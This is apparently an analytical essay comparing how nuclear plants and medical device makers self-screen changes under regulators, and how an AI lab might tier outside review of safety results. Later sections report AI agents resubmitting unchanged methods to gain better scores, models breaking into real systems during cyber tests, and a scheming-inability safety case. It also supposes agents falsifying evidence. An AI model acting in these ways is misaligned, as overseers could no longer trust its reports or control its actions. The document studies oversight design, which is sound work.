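A company can't amend an existing 510(k), so it has to file a new one when a change needs clearance. It can often use a shorter form, the Special 510(k), which the FDA introduced in 1998 and generally reviews within 30 days instead of 90. This form is only for changes to a company's own device. If the change requires performance data, well-established methods must exist for producing the data, and reviewers must be able to judge the results from a summary or risk analysis. The fee is the same as for a full submission.

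This adds a level between a letter to file and a full review. Agency staff still have to agree before the modified device goes on sale, but they rely more on the company's own account of its testing. They save time because the test methods are familiar. That would be harder to arrange in AI safety research, where the methods are often new.

### One alarm, several outcomes

One of the FDA's examples is a monitor that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient develops a life-threatening heart rhythm. Suppose, with invented figures, that under its cleared specification the monitor detects 95% of these rhythms and sounds the alarm within five seconds. Its maker is preparing an update to the detection software.

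In the first version of the update, engineers fix a coding error that delays some alarms to eight seconds. The update isn't a security fix, so the answer to the first question is no, but the answer to the second is yes because the update only restores the five seconds in the cleared specification. The company checks that the new code doesn't disturb anything else, runs its usual tests and writes a letter to file, and can then send the correction to hospitals straight away.

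In the second version, the engineers have tuned the algorithm to detect 97% of dangerous rhythms. This goes beyond the cleared specification, so the second question no longer exempts the update. The new algorithm might also miss a rhythm that the old one caught, and the patient could die. Unless the cleared monitor already has an effective safeguard against that, the company needs a new 510(k) under Question 3a. Even if neither question about risk required one, the company would still have to submit under Question 4, because the update changes how well the monitor detects arrhythmias. That is the FDA's answer for this example.

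The company could file a Special 510(k) if an established test on recorded heartbeats can measure the algorithm's new performance and reviewers need only a summary of the results. If the algorithm needs a new kind of clinical study that reviewers must examine in full, the company would file a Traditional 510(k) and wait about three months or more.

A third version reorganises the code to use less memory and does not change detection. The company answers no to all five questions and writes a letter to file. But if routine testing then shows that the monitor has started to miss a few rhythms, the company has to go through the questions again.

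As under the nuclear rule, a wrong judgement can keep a change from the regulator altogether. An engineer could cause this just by persuading herself that the second version is a bug fix.

### Changes to high-risk devices

Companies have less freedom with class III devices. A maker needs approval for any change "affecting the safety or effectiveness" of the device, without the word "significantly". It applies through a supplement to its original approval, and the FDA has several kinds:

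- A panel-track supplement is for a significant change in design or performance, or a new use, that needs substantial clinical data.
- A 180-day supplement is for other significant changes, such as to components, materials or software.
- A real-time supplement is for a minor change that the company and the agency agree to review together in a meeting or similar forum.
- A 30-day notice is for certain changes to manufacturing methods. The company can go ahead after 30 days unless the FDA objects.

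Some changes that make a device safer, such as a stronger warning on the label, can take effect while the FDA is still reviewing the supplement. Changes that don't affect safety or effectiveness go in the company's periodic reports to the agency, so the FDA learns of minor changes to a pacemaker that it might never learn of for an infusion pump.

### Approving changes in advance

These rules suit devices that change occasionally. A company that makes a machine-learning device may want to retrain it every few months, and each retraining could significantly affect how well it works. The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans as a solution in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. The company submits a plan with the device, and once the FDA has authorised both, the company can make the planned changes without further submissions. A plan should include only changes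 that would otherwise need a new submission.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The first describes the specific changes. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it against acceptance criteria fixed in advance, and releasing the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks. Plans can cover both automatic updates and updates made by people. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, and that version is current.

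The maker of Fibresolve, AI software that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, has used a plan of this kind. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the company had to show that the updated version met the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. It also had to keep each patient's data from appearing in both the training and test sets, and to confirm that the update performed no worse than the previous version in any subgroup of patients.

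In its original submission for the heart monitor, the company could have included a plan to retrain the algorithm on new recordings, with a rule that each version must detect at least 95% of dangerous rhythms without raising more false alarms. It could then release the 97% version without a new 510(k). The plan wouldn't cover a version that detected only 94%. Releasing that version anyway would generally be illegal, and the FDA could seize the devices or seek an injunction.

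Fixed criteria can still let a poor model through if the company tests repeatedly. Suppose each poor version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company retrains and tests 20 times, the chance that at least one poor version passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The FDA calls for makers to sequester their test data, which means keeping it away from the people and software that build the model. That won't prevent lucky passes unless the company also limits how often it tests. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, AI agents resubmitted unchanged methods to try to get a better score.

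The FDA's approach resembles the NRC's proposal to approve a plant's programme for validating computer models instead of every revised model. A similar approach might work for AI safety research, though neither agency has suggested it. The panel in the invented laboratory could use one of its 20 monthly slots to approve a test protocol and its pass marks, and the laboratory could then rely on hundreds of later results from that protocol. This would suit a test repeated on every new version of a model, but it would do little for a one-off finding, because nobody can set a pass mark for a conclusion they haven't anticipated.

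Companies have been slow to take up the plans. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* reported a former FDA official's count of about three dozen authorisations by August 2024, and Medtech Insight's *CDRH Tries Again On Proposal For Rapidly Communicating Policy Changes* put the total at about 107 by mid-2025. Of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a later study in JAMA Health Forum, which also found that most makers of AI devices weren't using plans and called this a "missed opportunity". The reasons can't be determined from these counts, but some makers may rarely change their devices enough to need clearance, and others may find it hard to specify their changes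 years ahead.

The law allows plans for other devices too, and the FDA drafted guidance for them in August 2024. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the final version as a priority. Generative AI is harder to fit into a plan, since a device that writes free text has no single score like the monitor's 95%. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for views on how to assess such devices. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency aims to draft guidance on them by the autumn of 2027.

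Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers and keep whichever version scores best. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's discussion paper leaves open what evidence a manufacturer needs for a change selected this way, and proposes that manufacturers obtain an independent clinical evaluation of any such change, even when an authorised plan already covers it.

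## How well has self-screening worked at nuclear plants and device makers?

Self-screening can fail in two ways. The company can sort a change wrongly, so that the regulator never examines it, or it can sort the change correctly but the people who check it, inside or outside the company, can miss a fault. Clearer criteria reduce the first kind of error but not the second. Separating the two makes the disputes over nuclear plants and medical devices easier to follow.

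### How much of the sorting the NRC checks

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) put the average at about 475 screenings of proposed changes and five full evaluations per US reactor each year, or some 49,000 nationwide. About 99% of proposed changes therefore go no further than screening.

These figures leave out amendment requests, so they don't give the ratio of self-approved changes to requests. Some requests, such as those for changes to the technical specifications, also bypass the evaluation. But if, say, two of the five evaluations each year ended in a request, a plant would decide more than 200 proposals itself for each one it sent to the NRC. The hypothetical laboratory sends its panel 15 of 1,000 results, or about one in 67.

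NRC inspectors check the sorting at each site every three years. Under the procedure in force in 2009, a team looked at 6 to 12 evaluations and 12 to 25 changes that the company had screened out. At the average rate, a site with two reactors would produce about 30 evaluations and 2,850 screenings over three years, so the inspectors would see about 20% to 40% of the evaluations but less than 1% of the screenings. If a company wrongly screens out a change, it writes no evaluation for inspectors to review.

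Inspectors pick the items that seem to pose the greatest risk, which the NRC calls a "smart" sample. This is a sensible way to use a few days on site, but the items aren't typical, and inspection reports leave out positive findings. Even a complete set of reports therefore wouldn't show how often companies sort items wrongly.

The NRC also gets information from the paperwork that companies send in. Its project managers are supposed to review each updated safety analysis report within 90 days, along with the company's 24-month report of self-approved changes. The Inspector General looked at 21 recent updates in two NRC branches. Managers reviewed five on time but took more than a year to review nine others, and only two reviews mentioned the self-approved changes. One manager thought another office read the 24-month reports, and another thought regional inspectors used them for something else.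 The sample is small, but it suggests that a company could describe a wrongly self-approved change in its 24-month report without anybody at the NRC noticing.

### Millstone: changes that nobody evaluated

At each refuelling, operators at Millstone Unit 1 in Connecticut moved fuel from the reactor into a pool of water. Used fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown, especially in the first days. The plant's safety analysis report therefore assumed that operators would wait 150 hours before moving part of the core and 250 hours before moving all of it. According to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999), operators moved the whole core too early in ten refuelling outages between 1974 and 1991. In seven of those, they started before 150 hours had passed.

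Because the practice departed from the baseline document, 50.59 required a written evaluation. In 17 years, the company never wrote one or applied the criteria to the change.

The company also undermined the prior approval it did seek. In 1988 it asked the NRC for an amendment to store more fuel in the pool, and supported the request with an analysis that assumed the 150-hour and 250-hour waits. It had told the agency that it routinely removed the full core, but not that it did so early. NRC reviewers therefore judged the pool against less heat than the plant's actual practice could produce. The NRC later wrote that staff had either failed to recognise the mismatch or recognised it and kept quiet, and it described the company's conduct as "careless disregard". An outside panel that sees only the developer's account of an experiment would have the same weakness, however well the developer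 had sorted its results.

NRC staff also missed chances to catch the problem. In November 1995 the NRC chairman, Shirley Jackson, wrote to Senator Joseph Lieberman about the inspector general's findings on Millstone. Regional staff had known that the plant removed its whole core, but not that this conflicted with the safety analysis report. Headquarters staff had opportunities to evaluate the practice but didn't take them.

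Somebody raised the problem in 1992, and the company reported it to the NRC in 1993, but the report described a hypothetical case and left out the dates of at least seven outages. In 1995 George Galatis, an engineer at the company, and a citizens' group called We the People filed a petition. According to the NRC's summary (1996), they alleged that the company had knowingly violated its licence for about 20 years and had obtained earlier amendments through false statements.

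In November 1995 the NRC approved full-core removal at Millstone 1 by licence amendment, with new safeguards. The agency had encouraged other plants to remove the full core, because doing so reduces some hazards during maintenance. The NRC also found that the early starts had caused no harm, since the pool never exceeded its temperature limit. In most of the outages, however, the heat had exceeded what the pool's own heat exchangers were designed to remove, and operators had made up the difference by connecting a second cooling system without approved procedures.

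A proper evaluation in 1974 would probably have led to a similar practice with better safeguards. Without one, the plant ran for years with a smaller safety margin than anyone had calculated, and the outcome was partly due to luck.

Millstone had problems beyond fuel handling. NRC inspectors found in 1996 that poor oversight had led the company to misclassify some material, equipment and parts from its suppliers. In December 1997 the agency fined the company $2.1 million, partly for failing to keep the plant as its licensing documents described it. The company kept all three reactors shut for about two years, replaced nearly all its managers and never restarted Unit 1. The NRC imposed no further fine for the early fuel moves, most of which were too old to penalise.

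### Was Millstone typical?

After Millstone, NRC staff compared refuelling practice with the licensing documents at all 110 US reactors. This 1996 survey is better evidence about the industry than routine inspections, because it covered every plant instead of a sample. Fifteen reactors at nine sites, or about 14%, needed changes to either their refuelling practice or their documents, which indicated that some had previously been refuelled outside their licensing basis. At another 18 reactors, the safety analysis report didn't reflect the latest licensing information.

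The 14% is the share of reactors with a mismatch in one area of their operations, not the share of changes that companies sort wrongly. A plant could have made thousands of changes correctly and still be among the 15. Staff also judged that cooling at every plant was adequate to protect the public. But the survey shows that Millstone was not the only plant that had failed to compare practice with the baseline document, and that routine inspections had not revealed the problem across the industry.

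NRC staff judged the rule fairly favourably. Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, reported that staff had concerns about only a small subset of the changes that companies evaluated. He thought companies that followed the industry's handbook were highly likely to identify significant changes, and that the quality of evaluations had improved since they began using it. This judgement was based on more than 30 years of experience, but it applied only to changes that companies evaluated, which would not have included the early fuel moves at Millstone.

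### San Onofre: a faulty design that passed the screen

Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators in two reactors at San Onofre between 2009 and 2011, and had expected the project to cost about $680 million. The generators are heat exchangers about 20 metres tall. Hot water from the reactor flows through thin tubes and boils the water around them to make steam for the turbine. The tube walls also keep the radioactive reactor water in. Each new generator had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, and a new design for the bars that hold the tubes steady.

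On 31 January 2012, less than a year after Unit 3 restarted with its new generators, operators detected a leak and shut the reactor down. More than 100 tubes had worn from rubbing against each other, and eight failed pressure tests. The leak was tiny. The company estimated the dose to a member of the public at 0.00005 millirem, against an annual limit of 100 (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015, *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*). Inspectors also found unexpected wear in Unit 2. Edison never restarted either reactor and announced in June 2013 that it would close both permanently.

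The cause was a design error. The water and steam in the generators put more stress on the tubes than the designers had calculated, and the tubes vibrated until they hit each other.

Edison had concluded that it could replace the generators without a license amendment, apart from some related changes to its technical specifications. This was common practice. According to the Inspector General, 53 of the 65 plants with steam generators had replaced them under 50.59 since 1989, while six replacements had followed an amendment.

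Edison's engineers identified three changes to methods of evaluation that needed assessment against the eight criteria. They marked the first seven "N/A" and decided that the changes didn't meet the eighth, which covers methods. The Inspector General found at least 14 more changes of method that the screening hadn't listed. NRC inspectors also found a mistake in how Edison assessed one of the listed changes. Edison had replaced one computer program for calculating stress with another and treated this as an adjustment to the old method instead of a new one, so it didn't show that the NRC had accepted the new program for that purpose.

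The NRC classed this as a minor violation because it saw no reasonable likelihood that the change would have needed approval. In October 2015, the NRC's *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*, which answered a petition from the environmental group Friends of the Earth, upheld Edison's view that it had needed no amendment. NRC investigators had also looked into an allegation that an employee deliberately gave inspectors incomplete information, but did not substantiate it.

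That official verdict is weaker than it looks because, according to the same decision, NRC staff chose not to establish conclusively whether the Inspector General's extra findings would have required an amendment. Officials the Inspector General interviewed disagreed about whether Edison had needed one. The leader of the NRC's inspection team thought it hadn't, though he allowed that his team might have missed something. The acting head of the reactor office said he couldn't tell because of gaps in the screening. A former deputy head of the regional office thought Edison should have asked for one. Edison's paperwork was clearly deficient, but nobody has settled whether it was wrong to conclude that it didn't need an amendment.

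Edison failed more clearly at checking the design than at deciding whether the change needed prior approval. The NRC cited it for not verifying the design's calculations of water flow and vibration, and rated the violation as having low to moderate safety significance for Unit 3. Dapas and colleagues stress that 50.59 is not meant to verify a design. Companies are supposed to verify it under separate quality rules before they apply the 50.59 criteria.

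NRC inspectors didn't make up for this. In 2009 a team of three reviewed the Unit 2 replacement as one of 35 items and reported no problems. The lead inspector for that item was doing about his second inspection of this kind and spent two or three days on the package. He told the Inspector General that his approach was to search the safety analysis report for "steam generator" and read each passage that came up. NRC guidance warns companies against relying on that kind of search.

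The former deputy regional administrator considered the design fundamentally flawed and believed the NRC would have rejected it in an amendment review. His view has some support, because a researcher on the inspection team ran his own model of flow in the generators after the leak and found inconsistencies with Edison's. But by then everybody knew that the tubes had failed, and the team's leader said the information about flow velocity probably hadn't been available when Edison made its evaluation. Reviewers who checked only Edison's reasoning about the criteria would probably have missed the error. They would have had a reasonable chance of finding it if they had calculated the flow independently, but an amendment review would not have guaranteed that they did.

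An NRC inspector checked whether Edison had departed from its approved method of modelling flow, the calculation central to the failure. The safety analysis report (FSAR) had never described that method. "If the methodology is not in the FSAR, they didn't depart from it," he said. This matters for tiered review because a company can need approval to replace a calculation that its baseline document describes, yet be free to replace a more important one that the document leaves out. A test based on the consequences of an error would have identified the flow model, since the integrity of nearly 10,000 tubes in each generator depended on it.

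NRC staff kept the rule as it was, but planned more training for inspectors and clearer guidance. They also found that a sentence in the industry handbook could be misread as letting a company compare a revised method with its previous revision instead of the version in the safety analysis report. Edison had quoted that sentence in its evaluation, though staff didn't think the sentence had caused the mistakes.

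### Device recalls, counted by route to market

The best-known evidence on medical devices is *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (2011), by the health researcher Diana Zuckerman and colleagues. The study covered the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 of devices that the FDA judged could cause serious health problems or death, and traced how each device had reached the market. In a recall, a company either corrects a product or removes it.

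| Route | Recalls | Share of 113 |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 80 | 71% |
| Premarket approval | 21 | 19% |
| Exempt from review | 8 | 7% |
| None of these | 4 | 4% |

The 510(k) and exemption counts come from *Report Blames Speedy FDA Clearance for Medical Device Recalls*, an account by Zuckerman's own organisation, the National Center for Health Research. The account also reports that 12% of the recalled 510(k) devices, about ten, had risky or life-sustaining uses and should have gone through premarket approval.

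These numbers are very weak evidence about self-screening. FDA staff had reviewed all 80 of the 510(k) devices before they were first sold. If those reviews missed faults, the FDA's light review was poor, and if the ten high-risk devices should have faced a stricter review, the FDA sorted them wrongly. Only the eight exempt devices reached patients without FDA review, and the FDA had decided in advance that devices of those types didn't need it.

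The study also doesn't give recall rates. The 510(k) route accounts for most serious recalls partly because it accounts for most devices. Maisel's *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data* counted 48,402 clearances between 1996 and 2009, an average of roughly 17,000 every five years. At that rate, there was about one serious recall for every 215 clearances. This figure is rough because some of the recalled devices were cleared before 2005.

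Premarket approval had more serious recalls than 510(k) relative to its number of reviews. It accounted for 19% of the serious recalls, but Zuckerman's organisation estimates that it makes up only about 1% of new device reviews. Premarket approval handles the riskiest devices, whose defects are much more likely to count as serious, so this doesn't mean that stricter review makes devices more dangerous. A fair comparison would use devices of similar risk that went through different routes and adjust for the number of patients using each one. It would also separate faulty designs from bad batches, since reviewing a design can't prevent bad batches.

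Zuckerman (2011) told a Senate committee that two rival studies had used the same FDA recall data. One was by Ralph Hall and the other by the Battelle institute, which the device makers' trade association had paid. Like Zuckerman's study, both found that most of the highest-risk recalls involved 510(k) devices, but their numbers differed somewhat and they reached different conclusions. The dispute was therefore mainly about what the counts meant. An FDA spokeswoman said of Zuckerman's study that even one recall was too many but that the 80 recalls should be "kept in perspective".

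In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, recommended that the FDA replace the 510(k) process, but the FDA kept it. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that wants stricter regulation, said the institute had found the process badly lacking in its ability to ensure safety. The institute objected to the legal test itself, because substantial equivalence to an earlier device proves little if nobody ever established that the earlier device was safe. It did not conclude that the cleared devices then in use were generally dangerous.

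An AI developer could make the same mistake by accepting each new model's safety test because the result resembled the previous model's. Every comparison might be accurate even though nobody had checked whether the original test measured anything useful.

### When a maker wrongly decides not to file

Recall studies can't show how often companies wrongly write a letter to file, because the studies classify each device by its original route to market. A pump that the FDA cleared in 2001 counts as a 510(k) device even if an unreviewed change in 2006 caused the recall. The letters stay in company files, so the FDA has no list to sample from.

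In one publicly known case, the Japanese company Olympus redesigned its duodenoscope, a flexible instrument that doctors pass down the throat to treat the bile ducts, and began selling the new model in the United States in 2010 without a new 510(k) clearance. The FDA later concluded that the redesign needed one, and Olympus applied in 2014. By then, American hospitals had seen outbreaks of drug-resistant infections among patients treated with scopes that stayed contaminated after cleaning. The FDA let Olympus keep selling the model during the review because hospitals depended on it, and cleared a modified version in January 2016.

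In the FDA's view, Olympus was wrong to make the change without a 510(k). Filing one in 2010 might not have prevented the infections, though, because reviewers would have relied largely on the company's own cleaning tests. Olympus pleaded guilty in 2018 and paid $85 million for failing to report infections properly, not for the missing 510(k).

The FDA's decision to leave the scope on sale also weakens the threat behind the rule. Once hospitals rely on a device, withdrawing it can hurt patients too. An outside panel could face a similar problem if it found that a laboratory had wrongly kept a result in the lower tier and had since released a model that millions of people used.

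### The case for letting companies sort

Neither record supports requiring prior approval for every change. If NRC staff spent one working day on each of the 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year, the work would take more than 200 people full time, and most of it would concern changes with no effect on safety. Dapas and colleagues noted that the NRC could spend more inspection hours on 50.59 only by raising the budget or cutting other inspections.

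Prior approval can also delay improvements. In the 1996 survey, NRC staff found that a number of plants had used 50.59 to add cooling capacity to their fuel pools. One had installed a system with two trains, either of which could handle the heat from a full core. Staff reviewed the evaluations for several of these changes and found them adequate. Under the stricter wording in force before 1999, some companies withdrew beneficial changes when they realised they would need an amendment.

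The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Experience with Making Changes during Construction under Part 52* gives examples of builders who had to reorder work, move resources and delay planned tasks while they waited for the NRC to approve changes to new reactors. The institute represents the companies that paid for these delays, and it wanted a more flexible process, but a builder with a half-finished reactor does lose money while it waits.

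Companies can also redesign a change to avoid prior approval, and the public suspected Edison of doing so. NRC staff saw nothing wrong with this in principle, since a design that meets none of the criteria for prior approval should preserve the plant's approved level of safety. The argument is sound as long as the company applies the criteria honestly and the baseline document covers what matters. Engineers who want to avoid a long review then have a reason to choose more conservative designs.

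The rarity of serious nuclear accidents is only limited evidence that self-screening works well. No US commercial reactor has suffered core damage since Three Mile Island in 1979, a span of roughly 4,500 reactor-years. After *N* reactor-years without an accident, the data are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with any accident rate up to about 3/*N*, so the true rate could be as high as 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year. That is almost seven times the ceiling for core damage in the NRC's 2026 proposal. The clean record is enough to rule out a disastrous system of change control, but not to distinguish a good one from a mediocre one. It also reflects other safeguards, including backup equipment and operators who shut San Onofre down quickly when a tube leaked.

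### What the two records share, and where they differ

In both industries, the most serious problems began with the baseline against which companies compared their changes. Millstone's operators departed from their safety analysis report without noticing or without saying so, and San Onofre's report left out the flow model. A device maker can show that its product matches an earlier one that nobody tested thoroughly. In the San Onofre and device cases, companies could have applied the sorting criteria perfectly and still put a dangerous product into use.

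Neither regulator knows how often companies misclassify changes, but the NRC is much better placed to find out. It oversees about a hundred reactors, stations inspectors at them, and receives a summary of every change that companies make after a full evaluation. The FDA oversees thousands of manufacturers and gets no such summary for 510(k) devices. The NRC could survey every plant in the country about one practice within a few months, whereas the FDA would first have to find out which changes companies had made.

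Failures also come to light at different speeds. The San Onofre leak set off a response within hours because plants continuously monitor the steam system for radioactivity, and only one company was involved. The infections from duodenoscopes appeared in different hospitals, among patients who were already ill, and it took years to connect them to the devices' design. A wrong conclusion about an AI model's honesty would probably also come to light slowly, through scattered incidents that each had another plausible explanation.

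## What would make an AI safety result decision-critical?

A laboratory that sorts a thousand results a month needs written criteria for identifying the decision-critical ones, and it can't simply borrow the criteria that nuclear plants and device makers use. Those criteria are for comparing a changed product with a version that a regulator has already approved. An AI safety result is a claim about a model rather than a change to it, and none of the most capable models has a licensed baseline document to compare the claim with.

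### What could serve as a baseline document?

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is the closest counterpart to a plant's safety analysis report because it shows which results support which claims. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The company reasoned that a model would need both great skill at stealth and an understanding of its own situation to do so, and tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have both.

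In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reported that they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as a research exercise. The case didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. It also didn't specify whether "the model" included the tools, memory and guardrails around it, or whether "internal deployment" extended to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. So if a laboratory with a case like this found that its model became stealthier when given a memory tool, nobody could tell whether the finding contradicted the case or fell outside it.

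The case also didn't specify how long it would stay valid, although it relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are working to improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already listed when and how to update a case after deployment as a question for further research. The nuclear industry has long had a rule for this, which requires each new evaluation of a plant to account for every change made since the last formal update.

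Risk reports are more current, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, requires one every three to six months. One of the main claims in the August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Four narrower claims support it, and one of them depends on the company's alignment assessment. An error in an audit could therefore affect the assessment, the narrower claim, the main claim and the company's judgement of overall risk.

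The policy also contains a weak version of the nuclear change rule. Anthropic commits to either keep its safeguards consistent with the report's description or track noteworthy departures and disclose them, generally in the next report. The disclosure comes after the change, and the company's chief executive and responsible scaling officer approve the report. Outsiders can criticise it, but the company doesn't need their approval before it acts.

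In the original version of a review published in May, METR (2026) did not think the February report adequately supported its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. If a laboratory accepted a new result because it agreed with such a report, the result would have the same weakness, much as a medical device can inherit the faults of an untested predicate. Outsiders may also be unable to see the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers.

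A published safety framework could supply the limits, as technical specifications do for a plant. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The study assessed written commitments, not practice, and at least one framework has changed a lot since.

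A company's safety policy is a problematic baseline if the company can keep changing it. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February rewrite moved away from such unilateral commitments, and Anthropic argues that pausing alone could leave the least careful developers setting the pace. The August risk report also lists updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company can have good reasons for such revisions, and Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the policy. But a nuclear plant can't move a limit in its licence and then judge its next change against the new limit.

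An outside panel could solve part of this problem by keeping a dated, unredacted copy of the risk report and treating each later result as a proposed edit to that copy. The laboratory would still have written the report, but couldn't alter it without the panel noticing.

### Listing the decisions

The simplest test starts from decisions instead of documents. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to disclose which go/no-go decisions they reserve for people, meaning decisions whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if they were wrong. Their suggested list covers:

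- approving a costly training run
- scaling up experiments
- deploying a model inside or outside the company
- weakening oversight of AI agents
- using a particular version of a model as the basis for further development
- approving, delaying or pausing development or deployment because of a risk assessment
- retiring or replacing models.

Pistillo and colleagues drew up the list to keep AI agents from making these decisions, but the laboratory could also use it to sort research results, by sending every result that informs a listed decision for prior approval. Companies haven't settled on lists of their own. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" without naming them. The best-known classification of AI research tasks, from Epoch AI, includes choices such as committing a lot of computing power to a project, but not whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

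A decision list needs no estimates of probability or harm, and an auditor can check it by looking at which results are in the file for a release. But it can select far more results than the panel can review. If 300 of the invented laboratory's 1,000 monthly results go into the file for its next model, the panel receives 300 results for 20 slots. The list also misses results that prevent a decision from being made. If a faulty test makes a model look harmless, nobody calls a meeting about pausing, so there is no file in which the test could appear.

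### Asking whether the decision would flip

The laboratory can apply the definition of decision-critical with a flip test, in which it supposes that a result is false and considers whether it would still make the same decision. This test rules out most of the 300 results.

Staff have to judge how wrong the result might be and whether an error of that size would change the decision. Suppose a framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model completes 20% of a set of cyberattack tasks, and the test is accurate to within three points. No plausible error would change the decision if the model completes 4% of the tasks, but a three-point error could if it completes 18%. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes a real case close to a threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low,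 but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A modest error in measuring how much AI speeds up research could change the conclusion about whether they had crossed it.

The flip test can also pick out one finding within a large body of work. In a pilot risk report on its Claude Opus 4 model, Anthropic (2025) described the document as "not currently load-bearing" under its policy, because the model hadn't crossed the threshold that would have required such a report. An error in the short finding that Opus 4 was below the threshold could therefore have changed a decision under the policy, while an error in the pilot's long argument about sabotage would not have.

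The idea of a decision-critical result comes from decision theory. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the reduction in expected loss from a signal when the person receiving it makes the best use of it. The value is never negative, because the person can ignore the signal, and it is zero if no possible signal would change what they do. Outside review is one such signal. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a firm that evaluated its AI agents, and argues that an evaluation is valuable only through a repair that depends on it. The firm received findings every two weeks for five months and changed its live system three times in that period. It may have bundled its changes, but most findings probably had no separate decision to affect.

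### The flip test as a formula

Suppose a result has a probability *q* of being wrong. If it is wrong, there is a probability *s* that the laboratory would have decided differently had it known, and the wrong decision costs *L*. Relying on the result unchecked therefore carries an expected loss of *q* × *s* × *L*. If an outside review would find the error with probability *r*, it saves that fraction of the loss on average. Sending the result up is worthwhile when

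*r* × *q* × *s* × *L* > *C*,

where *C* is the cost of the review and the delay.

Suppose *r* = 0.5, *q* = 0.1, *L* = 1,000 and *C* = 10, with costs in thousands of dollars. If there is an even chance that the decision depends on the result (*s* = 0.5), review saves 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 25 on average. This is more than *C*, so the result is sent for prior approval. If *s* = 0.01, review saves only 0.5 on average, so the result is not sent. The average saving equals *C* when *s* = 0.2.

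The formula leaves out the chance that reviewers wrongly reject a sound result. If they do so 5% of the time, and needlessly reversing the decision does 100 units of harm, the first result's 25 falls by 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.25, which doesn't change the answer. Wrongful rejection would matter more for a fix to a dangerous flaw, where delay can itself cause harm.

*L* also depends on whether the result suggests that the model is dangerous or safe. A laboratory that wrongly concludes its model is dangerous loses time and money on a needless delay, but if it wrongly concludes the model is safe, other people may get hurt. Reassuring results will therefore usually have the larger *L* and be sent for prior approval more often. The nuclear criterion on methods of evaluation is also stricter about reassuring results.

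### Why nobody knows the numbers

The laboratory can estimate *C* from the panel's fees and the length of the queue, and the panel could estimate *r* by reviewing results with planted errors. The other three are much harder to estimate.

To estimate *q*, the laboratory would have to check a random sample of its results thoroughly, which it lacks the staff to do. Important conclusions do get revised. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration left the models connected to the internet. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures than misalignment, because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models showed two forms of misalignment, recklessness and biased reasoning, and that it shouldn't have relied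 on what Claude said it believed. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had also missed a fourth incident, which staff found while gathering material for METR to investigate.

*q* may also be highest for the results that matter most, because an agent with something to hide would have little reason to falsify a trivial result. Anthropic's policy calls for very high standards of evidence if AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments and are capable of manipulating evidence.

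*s* is hard to estimate because companies rarely commit to what they would do. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that this vagueness makes companies' decisions hard to predict. Staff who want to avoid a review can say, perhaps sincerely, that they would have gone ahead anyway.

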